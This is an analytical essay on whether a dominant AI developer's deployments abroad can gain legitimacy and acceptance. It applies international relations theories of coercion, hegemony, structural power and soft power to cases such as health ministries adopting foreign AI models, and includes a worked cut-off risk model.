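# Legitimacy and international acceptance of a dominant AI developer's deployments

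## What it means for a foreign AI system to be accepted

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of firms in the United States and China. Governments, hospitals and companies elsewhere that want such systems have to get them from abroad, often from a supplier they distrust. Whether a dominant developer can win their acceptance is partly a new question about AI, but scholars of international relations have long asked a similar question about dominant states. Some hold that power is enough, because weaker states have no better alternative. Others think a leader has to attract acceptance or earn it by sharing control. Still others expect dominance to provoke resistance largely regardless of what the leader does.

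A developer's capability lead is the gap between its best systems and the best that others can build or obtain. Deployment means making a system available for use, and acceptance means that others are willing to let it operate among them.

A health ministry in a mid-sized country might want AI to sort referrals, draft letters to patients and answer doctors' questions about treatment. If it cannot train a leading model itself and the strongest one available is foreign, it may build its services on that model. It would then have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pass patient records through the system for years, which is a much larger commitment than buying a tool.

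As of December 2026, American firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest models open to the public. Customers can use these closed models only through the developer's service, which the developer can change or withdraw. Chinese firms, led by Moonshot, make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from the research institute Epoch AI, describes open models as getting closer to the best proprietary ones, though they still trail by some months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems in two countries, and classes every state except the United States and China as dependent to some degree. A ministry that wants the best model therefore has to rely on an American supplier that can switch it off, and if it wants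 a strong model that nobody can switch off, it will probably end up with a Chinese one.

### What each form of deployment leaves the supplier

With online access, the model runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents, and a doctor's questions are sent there to be answered. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching openness to a model's capability, lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, cap it, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access and discontinue the model. The paper lists these controls for safety reasons, and they are useful for that, but any of them could also affect the ministry. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an openly built search system, adds that the supplier can change prices, terms of service and permitted uses. It also reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic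 suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals.

A licensed government system runs the model in a data centre that the ministry or its contractor controls. If the system has no connection to the supplier, the supplier cannot monitor it or turn it off remotely, but it still holds the contract and provides the updates and the next version. People disagree about how much independence this gives a government. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French developer Mistral offered "sovereign" AI to sensitive organisations, including a disconnected mode. Sovereign AI usually means models, computing power and data that a country controls without needing another country's permission. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, pointed out that the word has a precise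 legal definition in France and that the offer did not meet it. SecNumCloud, the French security agency's label for trusted clouds, requires that a host not be subject to any non-European law. Disconnecting a system does not by itself meet that requirement.

Suppliers can also restrict a model to chosen partners. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends such programmes for models that cross a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. In these programmes, credentialed researchers may download the model or work with it in an environment that never hands over the raw weights. The supplier's main power is choosing who takes part. If partners download a copy, the supplier loses technical control of that copy and has to rely on their wish to stay in the programme.

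A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all control over it. Whoever holds the file can retrain the model, strip out its safeguards, build it into other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. A licence may forbid some of this but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that military users had taken up Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. The ministry gains a great deal from open weights, because it can keep records in the building, let outsiders audit the system and adapt it to a language that the developer neglected. But it still starts from the model as the developer trained it, which is why *Project Greenhouse* argues that weights alone may not give an organisation the control it wants. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that most states could control how a model is run but could not train one at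 the leaders' pace.

### Three reasons for the same signature

The form of deployment determines what the supplier can do to the ministry, but not why the ministry goes along. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Ian Hurd asked why states follow international rules when no world government enforces them. He distinguished three reasons an actor might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it calculates that obeying benefits it (self-interest), or it believes that the rule, or the body that made it, ought to be obeyed (legitimacy).

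A ministry that builds on a foreign AI system agrees to the supplier's rules on what the model will refuse to answer, which uses are permitted and when the service ends. It might agree because the supplier's government has hinted that trade or military help depends on it. It might have found that the system detects more tumours for the money than its competitors. Or it might regard the supplier as a proper body to set such rules, as most ministries regard the bodies that set drug standards. The contract and the usage figures would be the same in all three cases.

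Hurd distinguishes coercion from self-interest in a way that favours the powerful. Coercion leaves an actor worse off than before, while acting from self-interest leaves it better off than any other available option would, even if someone else has forcibly limited its options. Suppose the leading developer's government had kept every rival from building a comparable model. On Hurd's definitions, a ministry that then chose the only good model left would be acting from self-interest.

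People's reasons for accepting a system affect how long their acceptance lasts. Coercion requires heavy spending on surveillance, and compliance drops when nobody is watching. It also breeds resentment, which makes voluntary cooperation less likely the next time. In a hospital, for example, doctors might open the mandatory program, click through it and decide as they did before. Self-interested users are more reliable, but they keep reassessing and leave when they find something better. People who think a rule is legitimate follow it out of habit and need a special reason to break it. Legitimacy therefore takes fewer of the leader's resources in the long run, though Hurd thinks it takes more at the start.

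Hurd considers five ways to tell which motive explains an actor's compliance and finds all of them imperfect. Counting how often actors comply doesn't help, since all three motives produce compliance. Leaders asked why they comply give whatever answer makes them look good. A rule-breaker's excuses might show that they still feel bound by the rule, but insincere excuses sound much the same. Observers can also check whether other centres of power defend an institution under attack, though these may have been paid or frightened into it. The last method, which is roughly the one Hurd adopts, is to work out what the world would look like under each motive and see which version best matches what is observed.

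Hurd considers whether fear, calculation or acceptance keeps state borders in place. If it were fear, undefended borders would not last, and neither would Canada's border with the United States, which no Canadian defence programme could protect. If it were calculation, foreign ministries would constantly be working out whether an invasion would be worthwhile, and they hardly ever do. He concludes that most states accept the rule against taking each other's territory.

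On his account, the popular test of looking for actors who obey a rule against their own interests fails, because truly accepting a rule changes what people take their interests to be, so the conflict never shows up. The ministry's motive is easier to see when circumstances change, such as when the hinted threat lapses or an equally good rival offers a lower price. A ministry that leaves as soon as the threat goes was coerced, and one that runs a fresh comparison every year is self-interested.

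If a ministry never questions its use of a foreign AI system, it is harder to tell whether it considers the system legitimate. Installed software, like an existing border, is easier to leave alone than to change, because replacing it means moving records and retraining staff. Hurd's best sign of legitimacy, that people take an arrangement for granted, is therefore weak evidence here, since lock-in can also explain why nobody objects. Hurd also treats each state as a single actor, a simplification he admits is contentious. In a health service, the minister, doctors and patients may each have a different reason for accepting the system.

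### From reluctant use to endorsement

Because motives are hard to see, acceptance can more usefully be graded by conduct. The lowest grade above refusal is reluctant use, in which an organisation runs the system while objecting to it or limiting what it may access. Next is formal authorisation, in which whoever has the legal power to approve the system does so on stated terms. The highest is endorsement, in which public authorities recommend the system to others under their own name.

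For years, Microsoft's hosting of France's national platform for health research data had only the lowest level of acceptance, with one part of the French state using the service while another restricted it. The disputed service was cloud hosting, not an AI model, although one purpose of the platform is to train AI. CommentCaMarche's *Adieu Microsoft* (2026) reports that the authorities chose Microsoft's cloud because they judged that no other host met the technical requirements. The data protection regulator, the CNIL, opposed a non-European host throughout. According to Laurence's *Microsoft n'hébergera pas les données de l'Assurance Maladie !*, it never allowed the platform to take in the full copy of the national insurance data and granted only limited, temporary exemptions for particular projects.

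Sheba Medical Center in Israel is a clear case of authorisation. In July 2026 it became the first hospital outside the United States to get OpenAI's closed health product, on terms that include audit safeguards, according to *OpenAI inks 1st hospital deal outside US* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In February 2026, Rwanda's government and Anthropic announced a three-year agreement that covers the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and to reduce malaria and maternal deaths, and gives government developers access to Anthropic's Claude models. In the company's announcement, Paula Ingabire, the technology minister, called the partnership "an important milestone". In the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, she called it "an important step", and the ministry stressed "strong country ownership".

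A high position on this scale does not prove legitimacy. Rwanda also receives training and usage credits under the agreement, so self-interest would be enough to explain the praise. Conversely, a ministry may think a supplier is fully entitled to set its terms but still use the product reluctantly because it is clumsy.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standard

Hurd describes people's belief that a rule is legitimate and does not claim that the rule is good. He follows the German sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it had a certain kind of faith in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which legitimacy is a standard that power has to meet regardless of what people think. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for instance, held that an authority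 is normally justified if people do better by the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they judge for themselves. Applying Raz's standard to the ministry would mean finding out whether doctors who follow the system treat patients better, which a poll of the doctors could not settle.

The two senses can come apart in either direction. A good advertising campaign could persuade a public to trust a supplier that does not deserve it, and a careful supplier with fair terms could meet flat disbelief. (Which standards an international institution would have to satisfy is a further dispute, mostly among those who want the leader to share control.)

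Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, regards Weber's influence on this subject as close to a disaster. If legitimacy is only belief, he argues, the powerful can manufacture it, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 for want of better public relations. His alternative is that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their believing it legitimate. He breaks this into three tests, each a matter of degree:

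- The holder gained the power and uses it according to established rules. Failure here is illegitimacy in the strict sense.
- Beliefs that the dominant and the subordinate share can justify those rules. Where they cannot, there is a legitimacy deficit.
- The subordinate, or those among them whom their society counts as qualified, have consented through some recognised public act. When they withdraw that consent, the power is delegitimated.

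The ministry can meet the test of established rules by following its own procurement and data law. A foreign supplier looks weakest on shared belief, which for Beetham requires a source of authority that both sides recognise and a structure that serves more than the interests of the powerful. An American company's right to decide what doctors abroad may ask a model rests on ownership and American law, and it is far from obvious that those doctors' patients regard either as a reason to defer to the company.

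Beetham and Hurd disagree about consent. Beetham holds that signing an agreement binds the signatory and adds to the stronger party's legitimacy, even if the motive was pure self-interest. For Hurd, a signature given for gain is evidence only of self-interest. Rwanda's agreement therefore counts toward legitimacy on Beetham's tests but leaves the question open on Hurd's account. Beetham also thinks asking people whether they find a power legitimate is the wrong method, because the laws, shared values and acts of consent are all on public record. Surveys of trust in AI measure something closer to what Weber and Hurd meant by legitimacy.

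### Distrust of the system, its maker and its government

People who say they do not trust a foreign AI system can mean different things. They may, for example, doubt that it works. A hospital tool from the American data company Palantir is part of a £330 million contract with Britain's National Health Service. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reported that critics found the tool had brought no improvement, while the service's own data showed delays falling by as much as 28 per cent. Better measurement can in principle settle this kind of disagreement.

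Or they may think the system works very well but doubt its maker's intentions. A supplier could keep what doctors type, learn from it, or raise prices once the hospitals depend on the system. To address part of this worry, Sheba's agreement bars OpenAI from training its models on the hospital's data and requires it to keep that data isolated. Such clauses help only if someone can check that they are followed, which is the reason for the audit terms.

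Distrust of the government behind the maker is harder for a supplier to address, because no firm can exempt itself from its own country's laws. This was the main objection in the case of the French health platform. American law can sometimes oblige American cloud companies to hand over data wherever they store it, and Microsoft's good conduct would not change that. With a Chinese open-weight model, the ministry may instead worry about what the developer trained into it, since Beijing cannot switch off a copy running on the ministry's own servers.

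By early February 2026, three French ministers had to decide whether to move the platform off Microsoft's cloud in a single step. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) uses this choice as a teaching case. The ministers opened a tender that excluded any host subject to non-European law, and on 23 April the platform announced that the French company Scaleway had won it. Scaleway did not yet hold the SecNumCloud label the ministers had required. The legal objection to Microsoft had existed since the contract began, but for about seven years it had not been enough to end the contract. By 2026 there was also a French host that the authorities considered good enough.

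## The view that capability and dependence are enough

Some people think a supplier with a large capability lead does not need anyone's goodwill. On this view, customers come because nothing else is as good, and once they have rebuilt their services around the system, they stay because leaving costs too much. People who hold this view would have predicted that France would leave its health data with Microsoft until a capable French host appeared.

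### What a dominant state provides

The theory of hegemonic stability began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression grew so deep because no country was steadying the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his verdict that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". A steadying country would have kept its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lent abroad during downturns and supplied cash in a panic, much as Britain had done until 1913. Everyone benefits from these services, including countries that pay nothing for them. Small states therefore have little reason to contribute, and only a dominant state gains enough to bear the cost.

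Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, describes how a dominant state uses its position to set trade and monetary rules, stop others from cheating on them, invest abroad and pass technology to poorer economies. Other states go along partly because they grow richer inside the system than outside it, and partly because they know the leader can shut them out. Gilpin cites the economist Albert Hirschman's remark that the essence of economic power is the capacity to interrupt commerce.

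Kindleberger's theory fits AI only partly. A road is a public good because people can use it without paying, whereas the developer of a closed model can exclude any customer that doesn't pay or comply. That gives an AI leader more leverage than Kindleberger's stabiliser had, and a weaker claim to gratitude. An open-weight release is much closer to a public good, but the developer gives up that leverage. Critics of the theory doubted that free trade was a public good either, and concluded that an open world economy needs no hegemon. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thinks they overstated their case.

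Gilpin's account does not fit easily with the claim that power is enough. He writes that hegemony rests on a general belief in its legitimacy, and that it weakens badly if other states come to see the leader as self-serving. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, finds a similar ambiguity in Gilpin's earlier book *War and Change in World Politics*, where strong states create the international order but it is unclear how far that order goes beyond their power to coerce. A defender of the claim could answer that prestige mostly comes from power. A writer in Russia in Global Affairs, summarising theories of how great powers rise and fall, describes prestige as "reputation for power". If so, other countries' respect for the leader would grow and fade with its lead. But Gilpin also thinks the leader needs a good deal of ideological agreement from other powerful states, and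 it is hard to see how a reputation for strength could supply that.

He also expects leading economies to undermine their own lead, because the trade and technology they spread help competitors catch up. In the long run, economic strength depends more on the ability to adapt than on owning any particular technology, and this reasoning would also apply to a lead in AI.

### Power over the options

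Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, argued in *States and Markets* (1988) that the United States still had structural power, which she thought many of her colleagues had overlooked when they concluded by the 1980s that it had lost its dominance. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes her short definition of structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". Strange traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Whoever controls these shapes the setting in which everyone else bargains and seldom needs to threaten anybody.

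By the time a health ministry invites bids for an AI system, others have made most of the important decisions. A developer has decided what its model will refuse to answer and which languages it handles well. The American government has decided which countries may buy the most advanced chips, and lenders have decided which data centres to finance. The ministry then picks the best offer. Hurd would call that choice self-interest, but Strange's point is that others had already exercised power by deciding what would be on offer.

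Knowledge is the source of power that fits AI best. Strange noted that people who possess it can limit access or set the terms, and that this power may lie partly beyond the reach of any state. This fairly describes a private laboratory with a closed model. *Strangely inspired*, a more recent article, treats control over knowledge, especially knowledge that firms own and sell, as a main route to authority in this century. Gwynn reports that Strange's critics mostly fault her for disregarding international institutions. That criticism matters here because a regulator that requires data to stay under European law is also deciding how things shall be done.

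### Surveillance and the chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how ordinary commerce can produce this kind of power without anybody planning it. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because the customers and the information are there, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

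The main example for this view is SWIFT, the service that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, in part because they feared depending on a rival system that First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was building. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. Each new member made the service more useful to the others and harder to leave. Nearly every bank came to depend on it, and the United States and its allies could now oblige it to hand over information or cut a country off.

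To use a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can direct the hub. The European Union had SWIFT but only fragmented financial regulation, so it could seldom use SWIFT on its own initiative. The United States collected data on an enormous scale through its technology companies, but it did not cut other countries off from the internet, partly because it lacked the legal means and partly because several administrations thought an open network served American interests better.

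A closed AI model accessed online offers both opportunities. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 suggests that Washington has the legal means to force a cut-off. A disconnected system or a downloaded open-weight model offers much less of either opportunity.

AI differs from SWIFT in that a hospital can change its AI model without other hospitals changing too, while a bank that left SWIFT on its own would have nobody to send messages to. The AI chokepoint comes less from a network than from how few companies can supply chips, cloud computing and leading models, so a new supplier could weaken it without persuading thousands of users to move together. Farrell and Newman point out that oil, which has many suppliers, offers no single point of control. Gilpin thought people greatly exaggerated the usefulness of economic sanctions.

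### Getting there first

Lock-in makes an early lead last. Farrell and Newman take the idea from the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, who showed how a technology that gets ahead early, sometimes by accident, can keep its position because each user's choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next. To switch, the ministry would have to run new safety tests as well as rewrite its software and retrain its staff, so a rival that is only slightly better won't be worth the trouble.

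Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, apply this reasoning to American strategy. They think early entry matters most in cloud computing, because switching away from an established provider requires new buildings, software and training. The first provider can then sell other products on top of its cloud. It can also spread its technical standards, which gives its government influence when other countries write rules on data security and model safety. Their reasons to export also include Farrell and Newman's two mechanisms, which they describe as better visibility into AI development abroad and "a lever to deny adversaries access".

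US officials were already thinking this way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close partners buy advanced AI chips freely, barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and put caps and conditions on everyone else. The research firm Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim was to lock other countries into American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The Trump administration set out to replace the rule but kept much of that ambition.

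On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), an order creating an American AI Exports Program. Its stated aims include reducing the world's dependence on adversaries' AI and securing "our continued technological dominance". Groups of companies propose packages that must include every layer of the "stack" an AI service needs: chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular uses, such as healthcare. They also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. Packages that the Commerce Department selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and technical help. The think tank IAPS, in *Promoting the Stack*, adds that the deals must meet security requirements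 and standards that the United States has approved.

A ministry that took such a package could get its data centre, model and referral software from one American consortium, on credit from the American government. Strange would have recognised the credit itself as a form of power. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, agree that a shortage of capital holds back many poorer countries and that suppliers who bring financing have a structural advantage. As of March 2026, however, they thought American export credit and development finance still had to catch up by covering whole AI deployments, not only traditional infrastructure.

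At the India AI Impact Summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios offered foreign governments American infrastructure with the promise "They build it; it's yours." This is difficult to square with Lu and Winter-Levy's lever, because Washington cannot deny access to a ministry that fully controls what it has bought.

### Cheap and good enough

This view assumes that customers want the best system. Muhaj and Kennedy doubt that, calling a lead at the frontier "necessary but insufficient" because the frontier is a premium market and most buyers want something affordable that works in their own language on the computers they have. Just Security's *Shaping the World's AI Future* argues that being first with a technology has often failed to bring lasting market leadership, and warns that American control over access may push countries towards China.

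A good deal of evidence supported this in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged about 4 per cent as much for online access, according to Rhodium Group. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Alibaba said its Qwen3 models supported 119 languages and dialects, against twelve for Meta's Llama 4. Lu and Winter-Levy suspect some of the difference is marketing, but think even the marketing shows who is attending to these customers. Chinese state banks also lend for digital infrastructure without demanding political or economic reforms.

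One reply is that the standard for "good enough" rises as the leading systems improve. A model that drafts letters adequately may no longer be enough once the leading system can read scans or plan treatment, and patients will complain to their health ministry if neighbouring countries have the better system. Lu and Winter-Levy expect that in countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia the wish for the most advanced data centres may outweigh price. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the lead. Open-weight models trail the best by a few months, which is a short wait for a health service.

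The other reply is that the theory holds even if American developers do not win. A ministry that chooses a Chinese model because it is cheap, adequate and available has still chosen on capability, price and substitutes. Lock-in then benefits the Chinese supplier, as Lu and Winter-Levy warn. I think this reply succeeds, but accepting it means granting that a developer can lead in capability without holding a dominant position.

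### How much risk a ministry should run

A simple calculation shows how far capability can compensate for the danger of a cut-off. The numbers are invented. Suppose the foreign system is worth 100 a year to the ministry after paying for it, and the best alternative that nobody can switch off is worth 60. If the supplier cuts the ministry off, it loses 200, counting the interrupted service, the emergency replacement and the mistakes made in the rush. With a yearly probability p of a cut-off, the foreign system is worth 100 − 200p on average. The ministry does better with it as long as that exceeds 60, so the cut-off threshold is

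(100 − 60) / 200 = 20%.

The weaker system is the better choice if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above one in five. This high threshold gives the power view some support, because a ministry could think a cut-off quite likely and still be right to sign for the stronger system.

Suppose that officials, doctors or patients regard the supplier's control as wrongful, and that their resentment reduces the system's value to the ministry by 20 a year through protests, legal challenges and staff avoiding it. The threshold falls to (100 − 20 − 60) / 200, or 10%, which halves the risk the ministry can accept. If the foreign system were worth 200, the same resentment would only lower the threshold from 70% to 60%, so it matters more when the foreign system's lead is small.

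Resentment alone can even decide the matter. If the alternative improves from 60 to 85, the foreign system's advantage falls to 15, which is less than the harm from resentment, and the ministry should leave even if it is certain that the supplier would never cut it off. This is roughly what happened with the French health platform.

So far the loss from a cut-off has stayed at 200 however good the system is. That is unrealistic, because a ministry hands more work to a better system and has more to lose when it goes. Let the loss be k times the system's yearly value V. The ministry breaks even when V − pkV = 60, which gives a threshold of

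(1 − 60/V) / k.

However large V becomes, the bracket never exceeds 1, so the threshold never exceeds 1/k. With k = 2, which matches the original figures, the two versions come apart quickly:

| Yearly value of the foreign system | Threshold if the loss stays at 200 | Threshold if the loss is twice the value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 70% | 35% |
| 300 | no risk is too high | 40% |
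| 600 | no risk is too high | 45% |

In the middle column, a big enough lead outweighs any risk of a cut-off. In the right-hand column, the acceptable risk never exceeds 50%, and if a cut-off would mean losing five years' worth of benefits, the ceiling is 20%, even for a system vastly better than anything else. This limit is the most serious problem for the claim that capability is enough. A larger lead makes the system more attractive but also makes losing it worse, and beyond a certain point the two effects nearly cancel.

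Lock-in can also raise or lower the risk the ministry will accept. Once the ministry has adopted the system, leaving voluntarily has a cost. If that cost is 30 a year, spread over the period, the original threshold rises from 20% to (100 − 60 + 30) / 200, or 35%, and the ministry will accept risks it would have refused at the start. But if deeper dependence has meanwhile raised the loss from a cut-off to 350, the threshold falls back to 20%.

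The model treats the probability of a cut-off as a fixed number that the ministry knows, but in practice the ministry would have to guess it, and its own conduct would affect it. For example, a supplier's government might threaten a cut-off only if the country votes against its wishes at the United Nations, in which case the ministry could lower the risk by giving in. Hurd would call that coercion, and the calculation has no term for what the country gives up. A cut-off is most likely during a crisis, when it would do hospitals the most harm. The model also omits surveillance by the supplier's government. Finally, it ignores the possibility of using the foreign system for most work while keeping the alternative in running order, which lowers the loss and may be what a sensible ministry would do.

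Treating wrongful control as a loss of 20 is a further simplification that favours the power view. On Hurd's account, a ministry that regarded the supplier's rules as proper might never make this calculation. The alternative's value can also rise above 60, because its makers can improve it if enough ministries buy it.

If capability and dependence are enough, acceptance should follow capability, price and the lack of substitutes, whether or not people like the supplier. Countries hostile to the United States should use American AI about as much as friendly countries that face the same prices and alternatives. A scandal or a fall in a supplier's popularity should have little effect on use, but a cheap and adequate competitor should have a large one. A cut-off should drive customers away only if it convinces them that the yearly risk of being cut off is higher than they will accept.

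## The view that acceptance has to be attracted

Other scholars think that a supplier loses power when it becomes unpopular, however good its product is. In *Soft Power and Higher Education*, the American political scientist Joseph Nye defined soft power as the ability to get what you want through attraction instead of coercion or payment. He began using the term around the end of the Cold War, when many people thought the United States was in decline. Yerkes (2026) recounts in *Squandering Attraction* that Nye replied that they had overlooked a kind of power that led other countries to support American goals with little or no coercion.

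### Where attraction comes from

Nye names three sources of soft power and attaches a condition to each:

- a country's culture, in places where others find it attractive;
- its political values, when it lives up to them at home and abroad;
- its foreign policies, when others see them as legitimate and as having moral authority.

Because of these conditions, a government cannot simply order more soft power. Hypocrisy, arrogance and indifference to other people's opinions reduce it. Nye's example is the steep fall in America's standing after the invasion of Iraq, recorded in the 2003 Pew polls. Most critics said they objected to the Bush administration and its policies, not to the United States in general. People in most countries still admired American technology, music and films, yet large majorities disliked the growth of American influence in their own country. This combination is awkward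 for an AI developer, whose technology would bring a good deal of influence with it.

Nye regards the difference between hard and soft power as one of degree, with behaviour ranging from coercion through economic inducement and agenda setting to pure attraction. If the United States threatens to end military aid unless another country's health ministry buys an American system, it is coercing that country, and if it offers free usage credits, it is inducing it. If American officials get everyone to take American safety tests for granted, so that nobody proposes others, they have set the agenda. Attraction would mean that the ministry's own doctors want to work the way the American system works. Agenda setting is hard to tell apart from what Strange called structural power, so some of what Nye counts as soft power also supports the view that power is enough.

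The political scientist Janice Bially Mattern thought that even attraction could be a kind of force. When George W. Bush told other countries that they were either with America or with the terrorists, he made no military or economic threat, but a government that refused to side with America risked a reputation for siding with evil. A campaign to sell American AI as the democratic choice could put similar pressure on a ministry.

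Nye also held that credibility is the scarcest resource of the information age. People with many sources of news can check what a government tells them, so propaganda may achieve little or even do harm. The Globalist's *Public Diplomacy in the 21st Century* gives the example of the exaggerated claims about Saddam Hussein's weapons, which may have helped win support for the war at home but badly damaged British and American credibility once the exaggeration was disclosed. *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (Nye, 2019) discusses credibility, self-criticism and civil society as sources of soft power. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes its model's failures should be more attractive than one that publishes only its successes.

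### From attraction to a government's decision

It is less clear how liking a country turns into doing what it wants. Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, thought Nye's theory was difficult, if not impossible, to test as he had stated it. Nye had observed, for example, that American music and films were more popular in Britain, France and Germany than twenty years earlier, while American policies had less support. Nothing in the theory settles whether that counts for it or against it. Goldsmith and Horiuchi therefore broke the process into six steps, which would look something like this for the health ministry:

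1. An American developer tries to get a message across, for instance that its system has a good safety record and keeps patients' data private.
2. Some relevant group in the country receives the message.
3. Doctors, journalists and opposition politicians discuss what it means and put their own slant on it.
4. People's views of the supplier or its country change, or they don't.
5. If the public cares about the issue, the change alters what the minister stands to lose or gain by signing.
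6. If the gains now outweigh the costs, the minister signs.

*Taking Soft Power Seriously* (Kroenig, McAdam and Weber 2010) sets out three conditions for soft power to work and applies them to American efforts in the Iraq War, the war on terror and democracy promotion. The message has to reach its audience in a working marketplace of ideas and change the audience's attitude, and the new attitude has to influence political outcomes. These conditions look hard to meet where the state controls the press, or where nobody can punish a minister for an unpopular contract. However, Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested whether opinion mattered more in democracies and found no significant difference, though they had few countries to compare.

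A capability lead does not obviously make a developer more persuasive. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021) studied leaders' visits abroad and found that, in most cases, leaders from countries militarily stronger than the host had no advantage in influencing the host's public. The analogy with AI is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the strongest supplier will also be the most convincing.

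Attraction could also work on officials directly. Slaughter (2026), in *Does the Decline of US Soft Power Matter?*, reports that, according to Nye's longtime collaborator Robert Keohane, a state that foreign publics view positively can more easily persuade their governments that its motives are sincere. In the earlier calculation, the ministry did better with the foreign system as long as the yearly risk of a cut-off stayed below 20%. Officials who distrust Washington might put that risk at 25% and refuse, while officials who believe its assurances might put it at 10% and sign for the same product.

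### Troops, votes and exports

Before 2012 there was little systematic evidence that foreign opinion changed what governments did. Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein had found that anti-American views had no effect on a range of diplomatic issues. Goldsmith and Horiuchi looked again, using data on 58 countries from 2003. Gallup International had asked people there whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their country, and Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the negative share from the positive. They compared the result with whether each government sent troops to Iraq, whether it brought into force an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how often it voted with the United States on UN resolutions that Washington considered important. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles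 on the war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the UN votes, so they expected opinion to matter most for the decision on troops.

After controlling for alliances, aid, trade, wealth and other factors, they estimated how each decision would change if opinion of US policy rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above it:

| Decision | Unfavourable opinion | Favourable opinion |
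|---|---|---|
| Probability of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Probability of a court agreement in force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of UN votes cast with the US | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The direction of the result for troops is easier to believe than its size, because a model with twelve explanatory variables and only 58 countries can produce extreme estimates. The raw figures are less extreme, with 21% of governments sending troops in the half of the sample with the worse opinion of US policy and 55% in the other half. Spain and the Netherlands sent troops although their publics' opinions were among the lowest fifth. Leaders who had already decided to join the war may also have encouraged a favorable view of the United States first. When Goldsmith and Horiuchi used only surveys from before the invasion, the results for troops and UN votes held, but the one for court agreements was no longer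 statistically significant. They do not claim that foreign opinion always matters, and suggest it may matter only when the public is debating an issue intensely.

Their comparison of Turkey and Bulgaria suggests that a lack of hostility may matter more than attraction. Both governments wanted to help the United States, which had promised Turkey $26 billion. Only 14% of Turks and 15% of Bulgarians thought American policy was good for their country. But 66% of Turks thought it was harmful, compared with 28% of Bulgarians. Most Bulgarians were indifferent. Turkey's parliament refused to let American forces use the country as a base, while Bulgaria's approved participation by 165 votes to none. Likewise, it may matter more to a health ministry that its public isn't angry about a supplier than that they admire it.

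Buying an AI system is more like trade than like going to war. Rose (2015), in *Like Me, Buy Me*, tested whether countries sell more to those who think well of them. He used annual BBC polls from 2006 to 2013 in which people in up to 46 countries judged whether each of up to 17 countries had a mainly positive or mainly negative influence in the world. His model, slightly simplified, was

log(exports from i to j in year t) = γ × (opinion of i in j in year t) + distance, language and other ties + effects for i in year t + effects for j in year t

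The last two terms account for anything particular to a seller or a buyer in a given year, such as the general quality of its goods or the size of its economy. The coefficient γ then measures whether people who think better of a seller than others do also buy more from it. They did, and each additional percentage point of net positive opinion went with about 0.8% more exports. The result held when Rose used other polls or other sets of countries, and a check in the reverse direction found no effect, as expected.

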